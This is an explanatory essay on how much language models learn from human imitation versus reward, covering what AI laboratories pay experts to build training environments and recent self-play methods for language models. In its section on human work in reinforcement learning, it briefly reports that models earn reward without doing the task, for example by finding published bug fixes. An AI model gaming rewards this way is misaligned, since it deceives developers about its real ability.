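The 3 bits per token are an upper limit, as Ord stresses, and a model can't learn most of them. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.97, or 2.84 bits per token. Of these, 2.44 bits come from details no model can predict, such as the favourite colour of a stranger named Bob. Better training or a larger model could remove only the remaining bits, about 0.4 per token. If we count only those, the text of 100,000 tokens carries 40,000 bits instead of 300,000, which is still far more than one bit.

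Reward can also carry more than one bit if developers give partial credit. A score from 0 to 10 can carry up to 3.5 bits. A finer score can carry more, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Ord also notes that some bits of information are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use, whereas success or failure at a task nearly always matters for that task. His best guess is that because reward provides so little information, the abilities it trains are narrow instead of shallow. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, so new models repeatedly had abilities their developers hadn't expected. Ord expects fewer such surprises as developers rely more on reward.

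Yin and colleagues found that rewarding a model for good conversation improved its mathematics almost as much as rewarding it for mathematics did, which is evidence against a strong version of this idea. But they trained a small model briefly, and Ord's prediction is about much longer training, where such easy gains may have run out.

### Bits of selection

In July 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that language models still get their abilities mostly from imitation. He accepts that reward matters a lot, but thinks imitation matters far more. He estimates that even if half of all training computing went into reward, reward might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information. He also cites the experiments with repeated attempts and with reasoning moves, though he gives them limited weight because they used older, openly available models. His other evidence is that people can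 still read most of what models write while reasoning, and that developers continue to spend money on examples to imitate.

To make the claim more exact, Byrnes suggests counting "bits of selection", meaning how many times training doubles a model's chance of completing a task. In his illustration, imitation raises that chance from almost nothing to 0.1 per cent, and reward raises it from there to 90 per cent. He credits 322 bits to imitation and 10 to reward. He made these figures up, and they correspond to a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰:

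Imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) = 97 × 3.32 = 322 bits

Reward: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) = log₂ 900 = 9.8 bits

Imitation therefore accounts for 97 per cent of the learning. A starting probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is roughly the chance that an untrained model, picking at random from 100,000 tokens, would write a particular 20-token answer.

That makes the result very sensitive to the answer's length. For a particular answer of 200 tokens, the starting probability would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and imitation would get credit for about 3,300 bits while reward still got 10. Most of the extra credit would be for writing recognisable language at all, which every base model can do. If the same training is counted in percentage points instead, imitation adds 0.1 and reward adds 89.9, so reward gets 99.9 per cent of the credit. The logarithmic count is suited to measuring how far the model has come from random output, and percentage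 points are suited to measuring how often a user gets a correct answer at the first attempt.

Neither count works very well for text that passes from one model to another. When a company trains its model to imitate reasoning that another company's model learned through reward, Byrnes counts the benefit as coming from reward, even though the company doing the training used imitation. By that rule, some of what K2-Horizon learned from DeepSeek's and Kimi's demonstrations in its final fine-tuning would count as coming from reward.

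### How a few bits can change so much

Two days after Byrnes, Beren Millidge published an explanation of why reward works despite carrying so little information. Byrnes thinks it complements his own argument. Millidge asks why reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten training steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. If each step used 1,000 attempts, the rewards from ten steps would supply at most 10,000 bits, about what a computer needs to store 200 words of plain text.

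Millidge thinks reward succeeds because its bits are about the task itself. In the bug example, most of what a model imitates, such as the programmer's naming habits, is irrelevant to fixing bugs, whereas the reward trains it only to pass the tests. In his terms, reward has a higher signal-to-noise ratio for the chosen task, although it carries far less information overall.

As evidence, Millidge points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts generally works less well than reinforcement learning. If only the number of bits mattered, imitation should work much better, because it corrects every token. However, in reinforcement learning a model also learns from failed attempts, which this kind of imitation discards, so noise may not fully explain the difference. Millidge calls his account speculative.

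A model that already has the reasoning moves it needs can learn when to use them from a small amount of information. Venhoff and colleagues sorted reasoning into at most 15 kinds of move, and a rule for choosing one of 15 moves in each of 100 situations takes only 100 × log₂ 15, or about 391 bits. A few hundred pass-or-fail results could in principle supply that much information, but they could not supply the moves themselves. One of Byrnes's commenters similarly argued that a model's goals and reasoning habits may take far fewer bits than everything it knows about bakeries and their pastries, but that they matter much more to what it does.

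Another commenter questioned Byrnes's inference that 0.01 per cent of the information causes 0.01 per cent of the changes in the model's parameters. One bit of reward can change a great many parameters, because a reward shifts the probability of every token in an attempt.

In Millidge's view, reward can still move a model only a short way from where imitation left it. It can't teach language from scratch, because that takes far too many bits. He thinks this is why mid-training has become so important. Ordinary web pages contain few examples of an agent using tools, noticing an error and trying something else. Mid-training on such examples makes the model succeed often enough for the rewards to be informative, and brings it close enough to the desired behaviour for reward to teach the rest.

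Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trained its coding model Composer 2 by continuing the pretraining of an open model, Kimi K2.5, on data with a lot of code, and then using reinforcement learning. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower loss before reinforcement learning led to better performance after it, which fits Millidge's argument. If Millidge is right, harder tasks will need more reward and also more examples to prepare the model for it, although models could write some of those examples.

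### Reward's share of training compute

In 2016, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies the comparison to language models and suggests that, for agents, learning from reward may now use more than a small share of the compute.

Training with reward used a small share of the computing in some earlier models. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours to train, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). About 5,000 of those hours, or 0.2 per cent, went to all the stages that followed pretraining and training on long documents. V3 also learned to imitate reasoning from the R1 models, which were trained with reward, so this figure leaves out some of the reward training that contributed to its abilities. For the 32-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3*, fine-tuning and reinforcement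 learning together took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings, but pretraining still used most of the GPU hours.

Some specialised models have reversed the proportions, using more compute after pretraining than during it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports this of a coding model that received 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor on the same base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85 per cent of the compute was used on top of Kimi K2.5. That figure includes further training as well as reinforcement learning, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower by an unknown amount.

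Estimates for the largest companies' models are little more than guesses. Byrnes uses a figure of 20 per cent but says the true share could exceed half. He originally wrote that he vaguely recalled a figure above 50 per cent, and changed it after a commenter reported getting a guess of about 20 per cent from an AI model. Epoch AI also says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and thinks reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

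Even a reliable estimate of reinforcement learning's share of training would depend on whether it measured arithmetic or cost. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating attempts. At the middle of each range, reinforcement learning that used 20 per cent of the arithmetic would account for a third of the cost.

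A commenter asked Byrnes why companies would spend a fifth of their compute on training with reward if it were so much less efficient than imitation. A company that divides its compute sensibly will spend on each method until another dollar on either brings the same improvement. Heavy spending on reward is therefore good evidence that more of it is worth the money, but little evidence of how much it has contributed to the model's total ability. Because pretraining has strongly diminishing returns, another dollar can easily achieve more when spent on reward, even if pretraining supplied nearly everything the model knows. Byrnes adds that companies do imitate another model's reasoning where they can, because it is cheaper, but this can't produce a model better than any that exists.

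### Information and gains

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, which limits how much a model can learn from such rewards. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens on attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the model would get 100 million rewards, or at most 100 million bits. That is 12.5 megabytes, roughly the plain text of 25 novels. This could hold only a tiny part of what a leading model knows about law, medicine or Polish grammar, so nearly all of that knowledge must have come from text, most of it written by people. Detailed marks and the results of an agent's own actions would raise the limit, but the count is strong evidence that models still rely on people for most of their information.

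Such a count is much weaker evidence about gains, because the benefit of reward depends on the imitation before it. Shen, Li and colleagues measured this in chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on model-written reasoning in chess moves, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Models that had seen more human games started higher and improved faster under reward. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. The same amount of reward therefore brings a larger gain after better pretraining, so neither imitation nor reward accounts for a fixed share of the gain.

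For a chess model with 20 million parameters that had one attempt at each puzzle, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose with the total budget, from 5 to 32 per cent. When larger models had 16 attempts, more pretraining often helped more than reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues also found that, on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, though it strengthened some wrong moves too.

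Reinforcement learning's share of training compute need not keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) works out the best way to divide compute between training stages in a simplified mathematical model. In this model, pretraining always gets the largest share, while the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the compute budget grows. Commercial training differs from both studies in too many ways for either to predict what share a company should choose.

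## The human work inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so nobody has to write answers for it to copy. But people still choose the tasks, build the software the model works in and decide what counts as a good result. For an article on Epoch AI's website, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers how they do this.

### Building an environment for making slides

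ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, uses slide-making to explain what AI laboratories buy to train their models. If a laboratory wants its model to turn a spreadsheet of quarterly sales into five slides for a company's board, the supplier's engineers first build a copy of PowerPoint in which the model can practise repeatedly. Simple copies of websites cost around $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of the messaging program Slack. A laboratory researcher complained that many suppliers use an AI model to write website copies that are buggy and useless for training.

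Specialists then write the tasks, most of which cost the laboratory $200 to $2,000 each. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 copy came with 300 tasks at $1,000 each, the tasks would cost as much as the software.

A test suite can't measure whether slides are good, so the supplier might hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points. The rubric for the sales slides might give four points if every figure matches the spreadsheet, three if each title states what the slide shows, two if the charts suit the data and one if no text overlaps. Slides whose only fault is one wrong figure would score 6 out of 10, and slides that also have vague titles would score 3. The model can learn from that difference even though neither attempt is good enough to show a board.

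Experts may also grade sample slides themselves. During training, a program or a language model applies the rubric to each attempt, so the experts don't have to grade every one.

In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold describes similar work in medicine. Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, asks a model questions, sometimes as a patient and sometimes as a doctor, based on cases she has seen. She works for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories. Its experts agree on a rubric with others in their field and grade the model's answers against it. When Chiao finds an answer misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one.

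Some experts correct a model's reasoning line by line. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a friend who did this for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. He gave a model a mathematics problem and its final answer, and the model tried to work out the steps. He marked the first wrong line and wrote the correct step, and the model continued from there. A sound solution usually took up to three or four corrections. If the model solved the problem too quickly, he wasn't paid for his time. Corrections like these give a model much more information than a pass or a fail. Marking the first error among 40 lines can provide up to log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, and the corrected step adds more.

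Before training starts, someone has to check that the tasks are neither too easy nor impossible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 per cent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If it never succeeds, a second expert can try the task without seeing the answer, to check that the task can be solved. Once the model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, the laboratory may drop the task.

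The interviewees worried most about models that earn the reward without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution or read a later version of the code that already contains the fix. A model that makes slides could learn to write titles that sound like findings but are unrelated to the figures. One founder said closing such loopholes takes "many many iterations".

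Environments for repairing code need less new human work, because programmers have already supplied the bugs and the fixes. According to ChinaTalk, this is why suppliers spend large sums on companies' private code repositories. But a badly designed fix can pass the same tests as a well-designed one, so developers still need people's judgement if they want more than working code.

Interviewees found it easier to hire experts than to manage them and check their work. One researcher asked how a laboratory can know that contractors aren't using language models, in which case it would be paying expert rates for another model's output. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert said her client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task while tripling the workforce, which is unlikely to have improved quality.

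### What laboratories pay

Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of product for agents and reinforcement learning environments, said in February 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning. He said the share was probably below a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Scale sells these environments, so it has an interest in presenting them as the future, and the figure covers only its own work.

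Estimates of the whole market differ widely. According to Gold, the research company PitchBook put it at $17 billion or more in February 2026. *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work* cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that spending on data for AI will grow from under $1 billion in 2025 to almost $6.5 billion in 2027. Gartner must be counting something narrower, since circe reports that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024.

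Individual suppliers' revenues are more informative. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, The Information's report on a financial document from Mercor. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 per cent came from companies that develop AI models. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs reinforcement learning environments. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that a smaller rival, Micro1, went from $100 million to $500 million in annualised revenue in eight months.

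Much of this money goes to the experts, who receive about two thirds of Mercor's revenue. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives Mercor's own figures of over $4 million in payments a day and an average of $111 an hour. That would buy about 36,000 hours of work a day, equivalent to about 4,500 people working eight hours each, although Mercor has more than 100,000 registered experts. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that laboratories want three to four times as much work as the company can supply, but he has an interest in saying so.

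Chinese laboratories buy from the same companies. ChinaTalk puts American suppliers' sales to them at roughly half a billion dollars. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (November 2026), this figure covers data labelling in general, and nobody has published a separate one for environments. The figure comes from a Forbes investigation in August, which attributes it to industry sources and is summarised in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, those sources were two data-labelling entrepreneurs who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure is therefore a third-hand estimate of what six companies spend in a year.

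AI labs still spend far more on computing than on environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. Neither figure comes from a lab's published accounts.

When a laboratory spends heavily on computing for each task, paying more for a better task can be worthwhile. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* values computing at $15 per million tokens, the price customers paid for the output of xAI's Grok 4. At that price, an attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50. Mechanize expected attempts five times as long within a year, which would cost $7.50 each. It estimates that a laboratory will use about $2,400 of computing on each task, enough for 320 of the longer attempts. If a laboratory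 pays $200 for a faulty task and doesn't notice, it may waste twelve times that amount on computing. Mechanize builds environments and profits if laboratories accept this argument, but the arithmetic holds wherever a better task prevents that waste.

### Recording people at work

A rubric can score finished slides, but it doesn't show a model how to make them. If the model can't operate a drop-down menu, every attempt may fail. Recordings of people using software give it successful examples to imitate first. Scale AI's catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, offers step-by-step recordings of professionals working in office programs.

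Meta tried to make such recordings of its own staff. In April 2026 it announced software that would record US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in selected programs and take occasional screenshots. International Business Times' *Meta Installs Software to Track US Employees' Mouse Movements and Keystrokes* quotes spokesman Andy Stone as saying that models need "real examples of how people actually use" computers.

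Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations, and Meta switched the programme off. It was still suspended two months later, and Meta said taking part would be voluntary if it returned (Mathur, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, September 2026).

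It is unclear how much Meta gained. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, a manager said in July that the recordings had not gone into the company's latest models. That month, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the data had been more useful than expected. Both could be true if Meta had tested the data only in experiments.

Other companies want records of what employees write as well as what they click. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* notes that OpenAI was reported in January 2026 to be asking contractors for presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, with confidential material removed. *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work* reports that SpaceX told its employees in August that its AI, Grok, would train on their data. Micro1 announced in October that it would spend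 $1 billion over 12 months on company data. It also bid $12.5 million for the internal records of the bankrupt carrier Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages.

These purchases increase both the amount of human data models use and the share of their information that comes from people. Public web pages rarely show how colleagues settle on a price or what a manager changes in a draft. To build an environment around such decisions, someone would first have to know how people make them.

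Beren Millidge, who argued that the few bits of information in a reward are unusually useful, sees two parts to the industry's current plan. One is to collect human data on practically every economically valuable task. The other is to show models so many examples of people exploring unfamiliar problems that the models learn to explore in general. Developers would need people in each new field under the first approach, but would rely on them much less under the second.

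### Environments that models build

Models can also build environments. The K2 Team used its models to turn programmers' old bug fixes into about 64,000 working environments. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a single model both to design environments and to solve them.

The model first reads a human-written document, such as a page from a physics textbook. It then programs a small game, including the rules and scoring, and writes a hint that helps a player without giving away the answer. The same model plays the game 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it. In one game about audio, the average score was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it.

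A large gap suggests that the model could learn to solve the game but hasn't yet. The gap is small when the game is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or easy, because the model doesn't need the hint. SPADE rewards the designer partly for this gap and partly for games the model wins 40 to 60 per cent of the time. It rewards the player for winning. The designer also sees earlier games that proved hard and can vary them.

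Liu and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and logic puzzles:

| Training environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| 400 environments engineered by researchers | 53.0 |
| A fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without earlier games to vary | 53.2 |
| SPADE without human documents | 53.5 |

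SPADE's environments therefore worked better than the human-engineered ones, and better than those from a much stronger model that couldn't adapt them to the learner. But the average gain was 13.2 points on the four sets of logic puzzles, which most resemble the games, and only 2.9 on the other four tests. For SPADE and its variants, the researchers reported scores from the point in training with the best average on these same benchmarks, which makes the scores look somewhat too good.

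Without the human documents, the model kept designing the same games. A measure of variety fell from 0.68 to 0.04, meaning 100 games were about as varied as four completely different ones. The model once produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. The documents were web pages and textbooks that nobody had written for this purpose, so SPADE replaced paid task writers but still depended on human text for its ideas.

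In a second experiment, the model designed tasks that involved calling simulated software tools over several steps. Training on these tasks raised its score from 62.0 to 75.9 on one benchmark of such work, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on another that tests conversations with customers. These tasks are closer to office work, though a program could still check whether the model had changed the right records.

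Slides and legal advice need a different kind of grader. A reward model can serve as the grader, as one did when Yin and colleagues trained a small model for conversation, but it must first learn from preferences.

Reinforcement learning still needs information about whose preferences the model should follow. Foody told Gold that Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics for a model. He concluded that, because people disagree about what is funny, the company would need experts who knew the humour of each place. Invisible Technologies' *Expert-built RL environments* claims that reward design is "too consequential to automate", though Invisible sells experts' time and so has a commercial interest in the claim. SPADE is a counterexample for games with exact rules, because the model wrote the scoring itself, but not for jokes.

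### Whether the spending will last

Laboratories might be spending more because they depend more on experts, or because they are moving into many new fields at once. In the second case, spending should fall once models have learned those fields.

Expert work loses its value quickly. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, told reporters that he writes problems he expects no model to solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour, according to Dagens PS. According to ChinaTalk, a laboratory could eventually have GPT-6 Astra make sample slides, or even slide-making environments, instead of buying them. circe calls data labelling "work that eats itself", because models trained on experts' work can then produce similar data much more cheaply.

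But many fields are left. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that current public benchmarks for AI agents cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a US government list of what workers do. It counts tests instead of training environments, and some of the missing tasks are physical, but it gives a rough idea of how much is left. Buying 1,000 training tasks at $1,000 each for every uncovered item on the list would cost about $18 billion, roughly what OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. A large laboratory could afford that once, over several years, but it would be much harder if the tasks needed replacing each time a better model came out.

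The cost would be lower if skills carried over from one field to another. Rane told Kantrowitz that some do, but that there are "fundamental limitations". Rane's company sells environments for each field, so it has a commercial interest in that view. Yin and colleagues found transfer from conversation to mathematics, which suggests that a laboratory may not need to cover every field separately, but it doesn't show that a model trained on spreadsheets will learn to treat patients.

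Mathematics and programming, the fields that developers entered first, offer the best comparison. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for new tasks might be shrinking in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Demand remains strong in programming, where developers are moving from single bug fixes to environments that include a team's project tracker and other tools. Mathematics fits the idea of a temporary cost, but programming suggests that a field can keep needing people for years as developers ask for harder and more realistic work. These are a few suppliers' and researchers' impressions, though, and nobody has published spending by field.

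Total spending also rises when suppliers charge more or laboratories train more models, even if each improvement needs no more human work. Mercor's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the four months to June 2026, while OpenAI's spending on research computing was expected to double over the whole year. If other suppliers are growing as fast, paid human work is becoming a larger share of laboratories' training spending, though still a small one. Laboratories would then rely more on people for new gains, even as models take over the tasks those people taught them.

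## Learning without human examples

Some AI systems, most clearly those that play board games, have become superhuman without imitating people or practising on tasks that people wrote. Researchers are now trying similar methods on language models already trained on human text, and on small models that have never been trained on any.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned from human play. Its developers trained a neural network to predict experts' moves, then improved it by rewarding it for winning games against itself. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, a search program used both networks to look ahead.

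AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network's settings are random at first, so it starts by playing random moves.

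Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. It tries moves that the network thinks probable, works out the resulting positions from the rules, and returns more often to moves that lead to good ones. The share of simulations that each move receives becomes the network's new target. Here is an invented position with three moves:

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | New target |
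|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,100 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.20 | 100 | 0.06 |

The network preferred A, but looking ahead showed that B was better. When the game is over, the program also knows the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then lowers

(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + π₃ log p₃ + …)

where the p's are the network's probabilities and the π's are the targets from the search. A small extra term discourages very large parameters. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part is 0.64, and training raises the estimate. The rest is the same kind of sum that a language model lowers when it imitates text, except that the target comes from a search instead of a person. In effect, the network imitates a slower and stronger version of itself. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

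Rewards carry little information, and this method gives the program more to learn from. In its first three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, whose results carry at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. But the search also gave a target for every move, and training used about 1.4 billion positions, counting repeats. The program calculated those targets itself, from the rules and the results of its own games.

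### What the matches showed

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the score alone doesn't prove that human games are unnecessary, although it is often taken as proof. When Silver and colleagues tested two of the changes to the network's design separately, each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.

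"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" made a fair comparison between self-play and imitation by training the same network each way. The version trained to predict moves in human games started out stronger and was better at predicting what people would play, but the self-taught version overtook it within 24 hours.

The original AlphaGo combined imitation with self-play. The closest test of that combination is AlphaGo Master, which had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed features, so the match doesn't show how much the human games mattered. It does show that a Go program can do without human examples, which may even have held the earlier programs back.

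People still gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules, a scoring method, the layout of the board, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. It rediscovered several of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. It learned ladders only late in training, although beginners are taught these long capturing sequences early.

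DeepMind then generalised the method as AlphaZero. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, given only the rules of each game. But each game needed its own training run. A network trained on shogi can't play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

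### When self-play is enough

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and can see only part of the map, was harder to learn without human examples. A game involves thousands of decisions, and random play almost never produces a sensible strategy. DeepMind therefore began by training its system, AlphaStar, to imitate recordings of human games, and kept using human strategies in later training. AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019.

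Another difficulty appeared in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over Europe and usually need allies to win. In 2021, researchers at Facebook, now Meta, trained an agent from scratch. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human play. Meta's later Diplomacy agents combined self-play with a penalty for straying too far from what people would do.

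The difference between two and seven players has a mathematical explanation. When one player's win is the other's loss, the best strategy guarantees a result of at least

v = max over strategies s of [min over opponents t of u(s, t)]

where u is the result when s plays t. The guarantee holds against every opponent, including people, even if the strategy was learned without them. Silver and colleagues accordingly say that their method applies most directly to games of this kind in which both players can see everything.

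In cooperative games, practising with copies of itself doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people. Suppose two partners score 1 if they choose the same signal, A or B, and 0 otherwise. An agent that practises with copies of itself may settle on B and score 1 every time, but it will score 0 with people if they all use A. With ten such conventions, an agent that settled each one at random would match all the human choices in only one of 1,024 training runs, on average. More practice with itself wouldn't help, because the rules don't favour the human convention.

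Self-play therefore works best when the rules are exact, so the program can compute the consequences of each move. Simulation also has to be fast. If each game took an hour, 4.9 million games played one after another would take about 560 years. The score has to be clear, or the program can't select which games to learn from. Success also must not depend on sharing people's conventions.

Making slides for a company's board meets the first two conditions fairly well, since PowerPoint responds predictably and quickly to every click. It fails the other two because no rule determines whether slides are good, and much of what makes a title or chart clear is convention. Programming with a test suite comes closer to Go, although readable code also follows human habits.

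### Language models that set their own tasks

Self-play for language models usually involves a proposer that writes tasks, a solver that attempts them, and some way of checking the result. The proposer and solver often start as copies of the same model. The proposer earns a reward for writing tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, and the solver earns one for solving them. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder tasks.

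A common reward for difficulty is

1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It is highest, at 1, when the solver succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.2 when the solver succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, and to 0 when it always succeeds or always fails.

The methods differ mainly in how they check answers. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, the model proposes programming tasks and software runs the code to check the answers. R-Zero has no outside check. Its solver model answers each question several times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct.

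As with the chess model trained on human games, a majority vote fails when a mistake is more common than the right answer. Suppose the solver answers a question nine times, choosing each time between the right answer and one tempting wrong one. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time. If that chance falls to 40 per cent, the majority is right only 27 per cent of the time, and training will usually strengthen the mistake. Running a program can correct even a mistake that the model makes consistently.

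These methods are often called "zero data" because they use no new tasks or answers from people, but the models have nearly always been pretrained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) mentions only one exception among earlier proposer-and-solver systems, a system for formal mathematics. The rest start with a model that has already learned what a mathematics problem looks like and how people usually solve one. These methods make new gains less dependent on people, but most of the models' information still comes from human text.

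### Learning to use apps without human tasks

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play to tasks that take many steps. The proposer first explores an environment, such as a set of simulated phone apps. It then announces a task, carries it out and saves the result. For example, it might look up who still owes money for a dinner and send that person a payment request. The solver starts from the same point but sees only the task description. It succeeds if it leaves the apps in the same final state as the proposer did.

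The proposer has already done the task, so the task must be possible and nobody has to write a test for it. The proposer can also save intermediate states to mark subtasks. If it marks two and the solver completes one, the solver gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 0. This partial credit lets the model learn even when no attempt in a group completes the whole task. By the end of training, about 22 per cent of attempts received no reward, compared with 39 per cent in a version without subtasks.

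The table gives success rates in a simulated household (ALFWorld), a simulated science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and the simulated apps (AppWorld). The models had 4 billion parameters in the first two and 30 billion in the third.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
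| Reward on human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

In AppWorld, tasks the model invented were almost as useful for training as tasks people wrote. Training on both worked best in every case, although that model had 200 steps of self-play on top of its training on human tasks.

People had built the apps, though, and filled them with invented users and their records. According to *Explorer-Zero*, AppWorld's developers reported that generating its data took five months of human effort. The method saves a laboratory the cost of writing tasks but not the cost of building the software. It also needs tasks that change the software in a definite way. Comparing a new slide deck with a saved copy of a good one would be a poor check, because two good decks can look completely different.

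### Learning to judge open-ended answers

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a model called the judge to score the solver's answers on tasks without a correct answer. A judge that never changes can only teach the solver distinctions the judge already makes, so *J-Zero* trains the judge as well. Doing this without people requires pairs of answers in which one is probably better.

These pairs come in two kinds. The first has one answer from the solver and one from the proposer, which has practised making tasks hard instead of answering them. The judge learns to prefer the solver's answer. The second has two answers from the solver, one written in a single attempt and one assembled from its answers to smaller parts of the task. The judge learns to prefer the assembled answer.

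Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside judge. It picked the solver's answer in about 88 per cent of comparisons at first, and in about 66 per cent later, when the tasks were harder. It picked the assembled answer in only 21 per cent of comparisons in the first round, and in fewer than half until the fourth. By this measure, most labels favouring the assembled answer were wrong early in training, but they later became more reliable than those favouring the solver's answer.

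The method still worked better than its rivals. These are average scores for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero's score peaked after two rounds and then declined, while J-Zero's was still improving after ten. As with SPADE, the system that designed its own games, the researchers used the test scores to decide when to stop, which tends to inflate the results slightly.

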